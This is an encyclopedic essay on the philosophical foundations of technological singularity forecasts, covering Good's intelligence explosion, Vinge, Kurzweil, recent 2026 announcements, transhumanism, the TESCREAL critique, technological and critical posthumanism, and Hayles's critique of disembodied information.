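# Philosophical foundations of technological singularity forecasts

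## What singularity forecasts claim and what a foundation must supply

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress or machine intelligence passes beyond human understanding or control. Many who predict one expect it this century, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that it had begun. Singularity forecasts draw partly on measurements, such as how fast computers have improved, and partly on ideas that no measurement settles: that evolution has a direction, that history follows laws, or that a mind could run on silicon as well as on nerve cells.

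The word "singularity" is borrowed loosely from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it means a point where some regularity breaks down, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations fail. Vernor Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, named both analogies and added that nothing need become infinite. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had by then done more than anyone to spread the term.

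### From a conversation to a date

The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technology. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and its effect on how people live. This progress seemed to them to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's one-sentence account gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

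The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design a better one. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow as each generation of machines designed a more capable one. Later writers call the feedback loop "recursive self-improvement", whether or not the gains accelerate, and use "superintelligence" for intelligence far above that of the ablest humans in nearly all intellectual work. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did.

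Vinge used von Neumann's word "singularity" for what would follow from building the kind of machine Good had described. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote a short piece on it for the magazine *Omni* the next year. In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he complains as a novelist that the world will pass beyond human understanding once people create intelligences greater than their own. A writer who sets a story more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear war in between to keep that world intelligible. In 2001, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion had been slightly different, because von Neumann expected the future to become unknowable through very advanced technology in general, while Vinge expected this to happen because technology would produce something smarter than humans.

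Ten years after the *Omni* piece, Vinge's longer essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the idea widely known. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

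Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger public and gave it exact dates. In *The singularity is near*, Kurzweil (2005) derived them from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that biological and technical evolution speeds up exponentially because each stage builds on the one before. Notes on the book by the research group AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, give 2029 as his date for human-level hardware and software, and MIT Libraries (2011) records 2045 as his date for the singularity itself. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept to this timetable. According to the publisher's description, Kurzweil argues that AI will pass human level by the end of this decade and that people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. He also changed the predicted event again, by having humans merge with the machines that leave them behind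 in Good's version.

### Three versions under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2009) lists nine senses of "singularity". One is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. Sandberg finds three main groups among the rest, and these match a division that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) drew.

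In the first version, accelerating change, technology speeds up its own development, so each century brings more change than the last. In its strong form, the acceleration follows a curve smooth enough to predict when a given machine will arrive. The second version is the horizon, or event horizon, named after the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. In this version, knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as that mind, so nobody today can predict what follows its arrival. The third is Good's intelligence explosion.

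Yudkowsky argued that the three versions support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's hardware curve through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computers of 2099 means predicting beyond the horizon, which the second version rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its present pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the third version.

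Ordinary exponential growth shows most clearly that one version of the singularity claim can be true while another is false. Sandberg discusses an equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ sets how strongly existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. At 2 per cent a year, knowledge doubles about every 35 years indefinitely, but it is finite at every date. No year on the curve differs in kind from any other, so an observer in 1800 or 2100 would see the same shape, with steep growth ahead and a flat-looking past.

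If φ is greater than 1, the equation does imply a particular date by which knowledge would pass every finite level. This is called singular growth. If φ is 2 and growth again starts at 2 per cent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12½ and the third a little over 6. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Some economists reject such equations because they imply that knowledge would become infinite. Sandberg replies that a model of this kind can fit the facts well for a long time and then fail near the critical date, in which case the date marks a change of regime.

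Showing that technology grows exponentially is not enough to show that a singularity will happen in any particular year. A forecaster also needs to specify a threshold and explain why it matters. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expects new hardware by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts questioned this choice of threshold. The events he expects in the early 2030s, when machines would already be at human level, would seem disruptive enough. A threshold can also be crossed without accelerating growth. In another of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence grows linearly and still overtakes human intelligence on a definite date.

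### Five claims

Suppose an engineer shows that the rock under an estuary would hold the piers of a bridge and that strong enough steel exists. This shows that a bridge is possible, but not whether anyone will pay for it, how long construction would take, or whether it will open on schedule. Even if it did, it might put the ferrymen out of business and fill the old streets with lorries.

A full singularity forecast has five parts: possibility (it can happen), occurrence (it will happen), pace (it will be fast), date (when) and value (it would be good, or bad). Vinge's 1993 essay is unusual in containing all five within a few pages, and readers can easily see there how much the supporting evidence differs from one part to the next.

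| Claim | Vinge's version in 1993 | What he offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Technology can create greater-than-human intelligence | Four separate routes; wide agreement at a 1992 workshop that minds can exist on non-biological material |
| Occurrence | "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will" | Economic and military rivalry, which makes any ban a gift to whoever ignores it |
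| Pace | Probably faster than any earlier technical revolution | An analogy: human thought solves problems thousands of times faster than natural selection |
| Date | Between 2005 and 2030 | The steady improvement of computer hardware |
| Value | Possibly "pretty bad", human extinction included | An analogy with how humans treat animals |

The argument from rivalry concerns firms and governments, and it would be just as strong or weak if hardware improved half as fast. The hardware curve also has no bearing on whether superhuman machines would treat people kindly. Some of the claims do depend on others. A proof that machine intelligence is impossible would refute the second and fourth claims along with the first, because an impossible event never happens and so has no date. A proof that it is possible would do much less to support those claims. It would rule out one way for the forecast to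 fail, but the money could still run out, the design work could prove too hard, or a war could come first.

Vinge understood this better than his slogan suggests. In the same essay, he concedes that single neurons may compute far more than most people assume, and that if they do, hardware performance would level off and no machine would ever wake up. By 2005 he was calling the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future if there was no catastrophe.

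Claims about a singularity's pace and value are conditional on its happening, so one can hold that it would be fast, or terrible, while doubting that it will ever come. Vinge linked pace to value. In the 2005 talk he found many reasons for hope if the transition took years, and very few if it took under a hundred hours. Good's paper begins with the statement that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early. He and Vinge described much the same runaway but drew nearly opposite conclusions about its value, which would be unlikely if the mechanism determined the value. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, complains that most writers describe only a paradise or a nightmare, when a real transition could go differently in different places.

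### The word in late 2026

Public use of the word has shifted from the future tense to the present. In June 2025, the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay draws on all three versions, since the event horizon belongs to the second, the takeoff belongs to the third, and a later description of progress as "one smooth curve" of exponential growth belongs to the first. Altman also predicts what lies past the horizon, including robots at work in the physical world perhaps by 2027 and people in the 2030s who still love their families and swim in lakes. He therefore cannot mean a horizon in Vinge's sense, and seems to mean a point of no return.

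Others have since made similar announcements, which Kahn (2026) collected in *Welcome to the singularity*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had arrived, and Altman agreed in July. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1st. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun this year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and spoke of "the foothills".

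The evidence behind these statements fits some versions better than others. Incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled, and its newest business customers were earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's had at the same stage. These large changes show acceleration, but a very useful new tool could produce them without an intelligence explosion. The evidence is better for Clark's standard, that AI speeds up science until humans struggle to keep pace, because this is already happening in one field, mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems, and according to Kahn mathematicians may need months or even years to understand the proofs.

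The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputes that the third version has begun. He grants that AI systems now improve parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used in training them, but denies that this amounts to a process that keeps itself going without human direction. Altman largely agrees with him on the facts. In his essay, he calls the present loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. The two disagree about how much one can infer from the present loop about what comes next.

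With the date apparently behind them, many people have moved on to other questions. None of the six short views in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) includes a date. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discuss whether AI can have good values, and Altman asks whose values those would be. Kurzweil calls merging with machines a continuation of what humans have always done. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that the person who results may be someone else. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to take conscious AI seriously before long, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says AIs are not conscious and must not become so.

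### What a foundation has to add

A forecaster needs a further premise about nature, history, mind or value to infer from a graph of past progress that the singularity will happen, or to infer from its happening that it would be good. Such premises usually come from philosophical positions. Teleology explains a process by an end towards which it is said to move. Historicism, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, is the belief that history has laws from which one can predict its future. Either, if true, would support the claim that the singularity will happen. Two positions about the mind support the claim that a singularity is possible. Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. Patternism is Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information that can survive a change of material, and it supports the claim at least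 for the kind of singularity in which humans take part.

Dialectics is one of three larger bodies of thought that recur in the debate. It is the doctrine that things develop through inner contradictions that turn into new forms. Hegel developed one version, and Marx and Engels another. A writer who sees machine intelligence as the next such form has a reason to expect it that does not depend on trends in hardware performance.

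Posthumanism is a name for several doctrines. Technological posthumanism is the expectation that artificial or heavily altered successors will replace or surpass biological humans. The philosopher David Roden defends speculative posthumanism, the view that our descendants could become something wholly outside the human world and that we cannot know beforehand what they would be like. Critical posthumanism, by contrast, is a movement in the humanities that rejects the picture of man as a separate, self-sufficient, rational master of nature.

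Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, such as ageing and the span of memory. It is primarily a view about value, although many transhumanists also expect the future they want.

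## Transhumanism: from wanting to surpass human limits to expecting it

The biologist Julian Huxley was the first person to use the word "transhumanism", as far as the philosopher Nick Bostrom could establish in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). In a short 1957 essay, *Transhumanism* (reprinted in 2015), Huxley wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and he meant the whole species rather than a few gifted people. He asked for better education, more attractive towns, a policy to slow population growth, and techniques for teaching ordinary people spiritual peace, much as they might learn tennis. He did not mention thinking machines, and the movement's talk of brain implants came later.

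"If it wishes" makes this a matter of choice, but Huxley also wrote of an "inescapable destiny". He compared humankind to someone suddenly appointed managing director of the business of evolution, without having applied and with no right to refuse. The post is inescapable because human activity already steers evolution on Earth, whether people know it or not, but they can steer well or badly. Near the end of the essay, it becomes hard to tell whether Huxley was recommending something or predicting it. He wrote that once enough people believe in transhumanism, the species will be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's, and will at last be fulfilling its "real destiny".

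### Value and permission

Later transhumanists were more careful, at least in their founding documents. The modern movement took shape around Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More defined extropy, a metaphorical opposite of entropy, as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and extropians as people who try to increase it.

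An earlier list of extropian principles, which survives in Christian Transhumanism's *Principles Of Extropy*, includes boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. These are mostly rules for living that a person could follow without expecting any particular future. Dynamic optimism, which means fueling one's actions with positive expectations, comes closest to a forecast. But an expectation that someone adopts because it helps them act is not evidence about the future. In the 2003 list, which Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* reproduces, More calls the principle "practical optimism".

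Twenty-two people, including More and Bostrom, drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), and the organisation Humanity+ adopted a revised version in 2009. It opens by predicting that science and technology will profoundly affect humanity, which hardly anyone would dispute. It then describes possibilities, some leading to "wonderful and exceedingly worthwhile" conditions and others to the loss of most or all of what people value. It calls for research into both and favours wide personal choice over techniques such as life extension and memory enhancement. The Declaration contains no date and does not mention a singularity.

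*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the fullest argument for the value claim. A chimpanzee lacks the brain to grasp human philosophy or the complexity of human society, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that humans are free of similar limits. The ways of thinking and feeling open to us are presumably a small part of what is possible, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable. If Beethoven were still alive, he might have become rigid and bad-tempered, but he might also have kept growing to a maturity that nobody has yet reached. Bostrom thinks that serious possibility is reason enough to explore what lies beyond our present limits.

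Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory of value to argue that a way of life nobody can now appreciate can still be a value for people today. On this theory, a person's values are exactly the things they would want to desire if they knew them fully and thought about them with perfect clarity. People can therefore have values they do not yet recognise, and some of these may be ways of living that human biology does not allow. Bostrom concludes that the core transhumanist value is having the *opportunity* to explore them. In his view, everyone should be free to use or refuse enhancements, and other people's disgust does not normally justify stopping anyone. He adds that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism". A transhumanist could consistently accept all of this and still expect humanity to destroy itself first.

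### The argument from desire to forecast

Many transhumanists nevertheless expect humans to surpass their limits, and often fairly soon. The founding documents do not spell out how one gets from the value to the expectation, but the reasoning has to run something like this:

1. Greater ability, longer life and wider experience are desirable.
2. People pursue what they desire when they can.
3. The means are coming within reach.
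4. So people will pass the present human limits.

"Desirable" can mean that something is worth wanting or that people in fact want it. Bostrom argues that enhancement is worth wanting, but the forecast depends on whether people want it, and he could be right even if few did. Michael Sandel objects that the drive to master our own nature erodes the sense that life is a gift. Jürgen Habermas worries that a person whose parents chose her genes may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. Either critic could also be right about the ethics without making enhancement less likely, because people often pursue things that are bad for them. Their objections would affect the forecast only if they persuaded enough voters, patients or legislators.

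Most people would like a better memory and another twenty healthy years, but it is much less obvious that they want a machine cleverer than everyone alive, which could appear while human beings stayed the same. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, connects the two desires in an interview, Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). According to Torres, transhumanists treat everything as an engineering problem, and a superintelligent AI would be an engineer to whom they could delegate the redesign of humanity. On this account, they want superintelligence as a tool, and their desire for it is only as strong as their belief that it would do this job and that nothing simpler would.

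The history of cryonics counts against the premise that people pursue what they desire when they can. Cryonics companies freeze the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962, and soon anyone who wanted a longer life and could pay was able to sign up, but Bostrom notes that most people did not. Two of the early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Perhaps people did not believe cryonics would work, found it macabre, or had other uses for the money. Any of these reasons could also keep people from using a technology that did work.

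Whole societies can also abandon a project. In the early twentieth century, many countries ran eugenics programmes to improve the human stock, and the United States forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Governments still had the means to continue, but they ended the programmes, some slowly, because the Nazi murders had discredited the aim.

The premise looks stronger for AI, because far fewer people have to act on it. Each cryonics customer has to choose the procedure, whereas one laboratory could build a superintelligence regardless of what everyone else wanted. Vinge's argument from economic and military rivalry fits this case well. But if rivalry is enough to drive development, the forecast no longer depends on a wish to surpass human limits. A firm could build a superintelligence purely for profit, or a general for military advantage, without any interest in transhumanism.

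The remaining premise, that the means are coming within reach, is a shorter form of the forecast itself, and ethical arguments can't support it. Bostrom's history traces the desire to surpass human limits back almost four thousand years to the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who searched for a herb that would make him immortal. Alchemists tried to make an elixir of life, and Taoists in China sought physical immortality through harmony with the forces of nature. Benjamin Franklin wished that someone could steep him in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and revive him a century later, though he judged that he lived too near the infancy of science. For nearly all of that time, the desire produced no means of satisfying it. If our century is different, the reason must lie in biology or computing, so the evidence must come from those fields.

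Even a detailed technical plan for a technology may not be enough to justify expecting it. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, which could help to abolish most disease and ageing. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that non-biological machines of this kind were impossible. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but that little of the billions then being spent on nanotechnology research went to work that fitted Drexler's vision. He added that if the machines are physically possible, it is very difficult to predict how hard they will be to build and how long that will take.

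A transhumanist can make the premise easier to defend by weakening it. Bostrom says that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence, Drexler's machines or uploading (copying a mind into a computer), and points instead to genetic tests on embryos, prosthetics, anti-ageing medicine and drugs for memory and mood, several of which existed when he wrote. With means like these, the argument is fairly good, but it concludes only that people will surpass some limits, as they did when they invented vaccines. An argument for a singularity needs a premise about superintelligence, and people's desire to surpass their limits does not reduce the support that premise needs.

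This gap is easy to miss when a writer presents the technology as already on its way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two corporate essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. One device it identifies is dividing history into named ages, with AGI as the next. This makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like steps in a process that nobody chose. The criticism does not make AGI less likely, since the firms may well succeed, but it does change what kind of claim the premise is. If the means are coming within reach because people are funding them, the premise depends on those people continuing to do so.

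### A duty to bring the event about

Singularitarianism adds an obligation to act. The extropian Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, introduced the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in a singularity. It later came to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about and make it go well. Both uses survive, which causes some confusion. For example, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defines singularitarianism only as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.

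The activist version appears to face a dilemma, because nobody needs to work for a singularity that is coming anyway, and one that depends on their work may not come. Most singularitarians could reply that their efforts affect when the singularity comes and how well it goes, even if someone would eventually build the machine without them. That reply is sensible, but it means that the duty to work for the singularity presupposes a good chance that it can happen, and so cannot be used to prove that it will.

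Bostrom provides the strongest reason for haste. He notes that about 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies that might have let them become posthuman, so the sooner these arrive the better, other things being equal. But his most basic condition for the whole project is security against human extinction, which would leave no one to pursue it. People with the same values can therefore disagree about whether to hurry or wait, depending on how high they think the risk of extinction is.

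Yudkowsky is the best-known case. In 2000 he wrote a set of principles for singularitarians, but he now argues for an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to build a general AI that would not wipe out humanity. He still expects superhuman AI to have enormous effects if someone builds it, and he wants to prevent it because of what he thinks those effects would be. People who accept a duty to build such an AI make the forecast a little more likely to come true, and this feedback bears on whether anyone can predict technology at all.

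### Transhumanists who expect a surge

Many committed transhumanists doubt that a singularity will happen, which suggests that wanting to surpass human limits does not naturally lead to expecting one. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists held "diverging views": some thought a singularity likely, and others thought it more probable that AI would never bring any very sudden and dramatic change. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013), devotes one of its nine parts to the singularity. A critical discussion of Vinge, with eight contributors including Bostrom and More, takes up a third of the chapters in that part.

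Max More has argued this point for decades. In a 1998 exchange on the extropians' mailing list, which Finney (1998) quotes, the economist Robin Hanson recalled that he and More had both objected to Vinge's claim about timing. Three years later More called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". The writer Damien Broderick, who had used the image of a spike himself, replied in *That swell spike* (2001) that this was a matter of perspective, since what feels like a swell to people living through it looks like a spike on a chart of technology over thousands of years.

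Broderick is right about ordinary exponential growth, which has no special year, so people who disagree only about how to draw the chart may agree about the facts. But the reply does not work for an intelligence explosion. Whether machines take a weekend or thirty years to go from human level to far beyond it is a question of fact, however the chart is drawn.

More later called his alternative a "surge". He told an interviewer that the singularity seemed "a little bit too 'singular'" because it assumes that all the different technologies converge and take off at the same pace (33rd Square, *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity*, 2012). He thought a surge more likely, or a series of them, each of which might slow down or trail off. On his blog Strategic Philosophy (2009), he had already placed the two on a scale of scenarios. Change in a surge is exponential at least some of the time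 and for many technologies, with setbacks in between, while change in a singularity is faster than exponential. He still expected much more change between 2010 and 2060 than in the previous fifty years.

More wants longer lives and greater intelligence as much as Kurzweil does, and in their dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* he praised the "delightful clarity" that Kurzweil brought to transhumanist questions. He disagrees with Kurzweil about facts, such as whether progress in one technology pulls the others along, and how far economic and social institutions slow the spread of a new invention. He returned to the subject in 2025, when his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* carried essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". In a passage that a reader quotes, More asks whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding both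 an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. A transhumanist can apparently hope for the first of these three versions of the singularity and hope to avoid the other two.

### The TESCREAL critique

Critics have paid more attention to where the forecast came from and whom it serves. The best-known criticism of this kind is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, which Gebru's research institute introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is close to extropianism but emphasizes spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that effects on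 the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven form one bundle, with shared ancestry and membership, that drives the race to build AGI.

According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to eugenics, which they divide into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Gebru and Torres also think the old attitudes have lasted, and they cite statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray's work, which they regard as scientific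 racism.

Huxley is the obvious link between transhumanism and eugenics. He was president of the Eugenics Society, although Globaia's guide to the paper dates his presidency to 1959–1962, after his essay. The essay is better evidence, because in it Huxley says that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim, and that this calls for a concerted policy on population. Bostrom and the Declaration differ from Huxley on coercion. Bostrom cites eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust collective decisions about modifying people, and he leaves the choice to individuals. Gebru and Torres doubt that this breaks the connection, which is understandable, since free individual choices could still favour the same traits.

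*Against TESCREALISM*, an essay by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin. The blogger says that by this standard, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The objection is correct about truth, since whether a machine can outthink every human does not depend on Huxley's politics. But a belief's origin matters more when little else supports it. If someone expects a singularity only because they long for it, their confidence is not evidence that it will happen, although it still may. Longing cannot explain every such expectation, however, because Yudkowsky and others expect superhuman AI and dread it.

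In a related criticism, *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not in practice include Black and marginalised people. Bostrom did require that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he called it "sub-optimal" if only a tiny elite had it. But as with the larger argument, showing that everyone ought to have access gives no reason to expect that they will.

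Gebru and Torres point out that the communities overlap heavily and that Altman and Musk, among others, fit several of the labels. Brennan replies that this overlap does not show that the communities share a creed. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also put the investor Marc Andreessen in the same bundle as Yudkowsky, although Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that those who delay it will be responsible for deaths. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a political version of this reply in an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), arguing that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. Defenders of the label answer that nearly all of the terms fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that grouping people by what they have in common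 is normal practice in intellectual history.

Brennan grants part of this, arguing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can quarrel as they do only because they agree on so much, as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Only the last belief is plainly about values. On Brennan's account, then, factual expectations close to the singularity forecast itself do much to hold the bundle together, but people who share them draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

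Gebru and Torres's claim about function is the most relevant to whether a singularity will happen. They argue that these ideologies have motivated much of the funding and research for AGI, even though many who work on it do not share them. Sirius's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* quotes an article in which Torres calls superintelligent AGI the "most straightforward way" to reach the utopia that believers want. Gebru and Torres add that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do. They also think a system meant for every task is unsafe by design, because nobody can devise adequate tests for it.

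If they are right about the funding, the desire to surpass human limits has had a real effect by directing money to research. That would make it a cause of the singularity if one occurs, but not evidence that one can occur, since rich people also funded alchemy. The causal claim is also hard to test, because investors seeking only profit might have paid for much the same research. *TESCREAL*, Torres's later reference entry, examines who founded the leading AI companies and why, which is probably the best place to look for evidence. Ideology may well have determined who started early, when there was little money to be made, but it explains less about why the race continues now that so many other people want to win it.

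## Posthumanism: three doctrines under one name

Transhumanists hope that human beings will surpass their present limits. Since the mid-1980s, a few scientists have predicted that machines will surpass and replace human beings. Many writers call both groups transhumanists. In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021), the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger argues for distinguishing the two and calls the expectation of artificial successors "technological posthumanism."

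The other two doctrines called posthumanism do not predict that machines will replace people. Critical posthumanists deny that people were ever self-contained reasoners, but they make no forecast about machines. Roden claims only that our descendants could stop being human.

### Machines as descendants

Krüger names four main proponents of technological posthumanism: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Minsky's former student Kurzweil. Until the early 2000s, none of them referred to the transhumanist movement, and they rarely wrote about its usual subjects, such as smart drugs, diets and cryonics. Transhumanists expect humankind to keep developing with the help of technology, whereas these four expected robots and AI to carry evolution forward, with human immortality inside a computer as what Krüger calls "a welcome side effect".

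Moravec was the most direct. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which he wrote, "This is the end." He expected machines to grow from simple devices into something "transcending everything we know", and thought people could take pride when the machines called themselves our descendants. A year later, in *Mind Children*, he described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Individual people might still take part by having a machine scan their brains and run the simulations on a computer, while biological humanity slowly died out.

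Minsky supplied the theory of human nature behind this, which is that a human being is a particular type of information-processing machine. Tipler added a reason from cosmology, that only computers could carry human life on after the sun burns out. Leaving the cosmology aside, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human being is a machine that processes information.
2. Artificial machines can do the same work, and they improve much faster than genes do.
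3. So artificial machines will come to process information better than humans.
4. Whatever processes information better replaces whatever does it worse.
5. So artificial machines will replace humans.

Moravec and Kurzweil gave many figures on the growth of computing power, which support the second step but not the fourth. Bacteria process far less information than people do, yet vastly outnumber them. One kind of creature usually displaces another when both need the same scarce resource, so the argument needs a further premise about competition. Moravec had one in mind, since he described evolution as an arms race. But whether machines would compete with people for land and energy depends on what the machines do, which a graph of processing speed doesn't show.

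The word "descendants" also makes replacement sound welcome, since most parents hope their children will outlive them. But parents who die before their children have usually lived their own lives, and they leave the world to other humans, whereas in Moravec's succession the human children are replaced too.

The proponents' dates have not held up well. Moravec and Minsky grew more cautious with age, and in their last estimates they expected superhuman AI no earlier than 2050. Krüger also describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of MIT about colleagues who hoped to upload their brains. Almost all the futurists she had looked at predicted that immortality would arrive at about the time they turned 70. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it is weak evidence about whether the machines are possible. Krüger concludes that the singularity is more a cultural idea than a technological one,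 though he says he is not assessing its feasibility.

### Critical posthumanism and the figure of Man

Stefan Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism Ten Years On* (2024), connects critical posthumanism with the deconstruction of anthropocentrism, the habit of treating humans as the centre and measure of everything. The "post" does not mean a time when humans are gone. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), he adds that humans must not "argue themselves out of the picture", because they have a special responsibility in the present ecological crisis. People who hold this view do not look forward to Moravec's succession.

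Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) begins with Leonardo's drawing of a perfectly proportioned man inside a circle and a square. She argues that European humanism took this healthy white man as the standard for everyone, and that many people have never counted as fully human by it. For her, a person exists only through relations with other people, animals, the earth and technology. Francesca Ferrando's *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019) rejects human-centredness and the dualisms that support it, such as mind against body and nature against culture. Ferrando has also called transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" because it intensifies the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress.

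This bears mainly on the claim that a singularity would be good. A forecaster who writes that "we" will overcome our limits has to say who "we" includes and whose idea of a limit is being used. An engineer who regards the body as a badly designed container for a mind will call a change an improvement, while someone who thinks that bodies and relationships make people who they are may call the same change a loss. But neither Braidotti nor Ferrando gives a reason to think that machines could not outperform people at designing machines.

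### Hayles on bodiless information

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles made the objection that addresses the forecasts most directly. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she recalls reading Moravec's description of a robot surgeon that strips away a patient's brain layer by layer and copies the information into a computer, where the patient wakes up with the same mind. She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body.

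Her argument has three steps. First, she claims that Moravec treats information as if it had no body. On this view, information is a pattern that can pass from one material to another without changing, and a mind is such a pattern.

The second is that people made this idea at a particular time and for a particular purpose. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable the message was. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether it is telegraphed or shouted. Shannon deliberately left out what the message means and what it does to the person who receives it. The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed measuring information instead by the change it made in the receiver. That would have kept information tied to a body and a situation, but it required a way of measuring states of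 mind, which nobody had. Hayles traces how Shannon's definition prevailed over MacKay's at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where mathematicians, engineers and biologists laid the foundations of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

From this she concludes that forecasts in which minds move between bodies are circular. Shannon left the body out of his concept of information because telephone engineering didn't require it. Someone who then applies the concept to people and finds that the body does not matter is only repeating Shannon's starting assumption. Moravec likewise stipulates that the patient in his story wakes up, without showing that this would happen.

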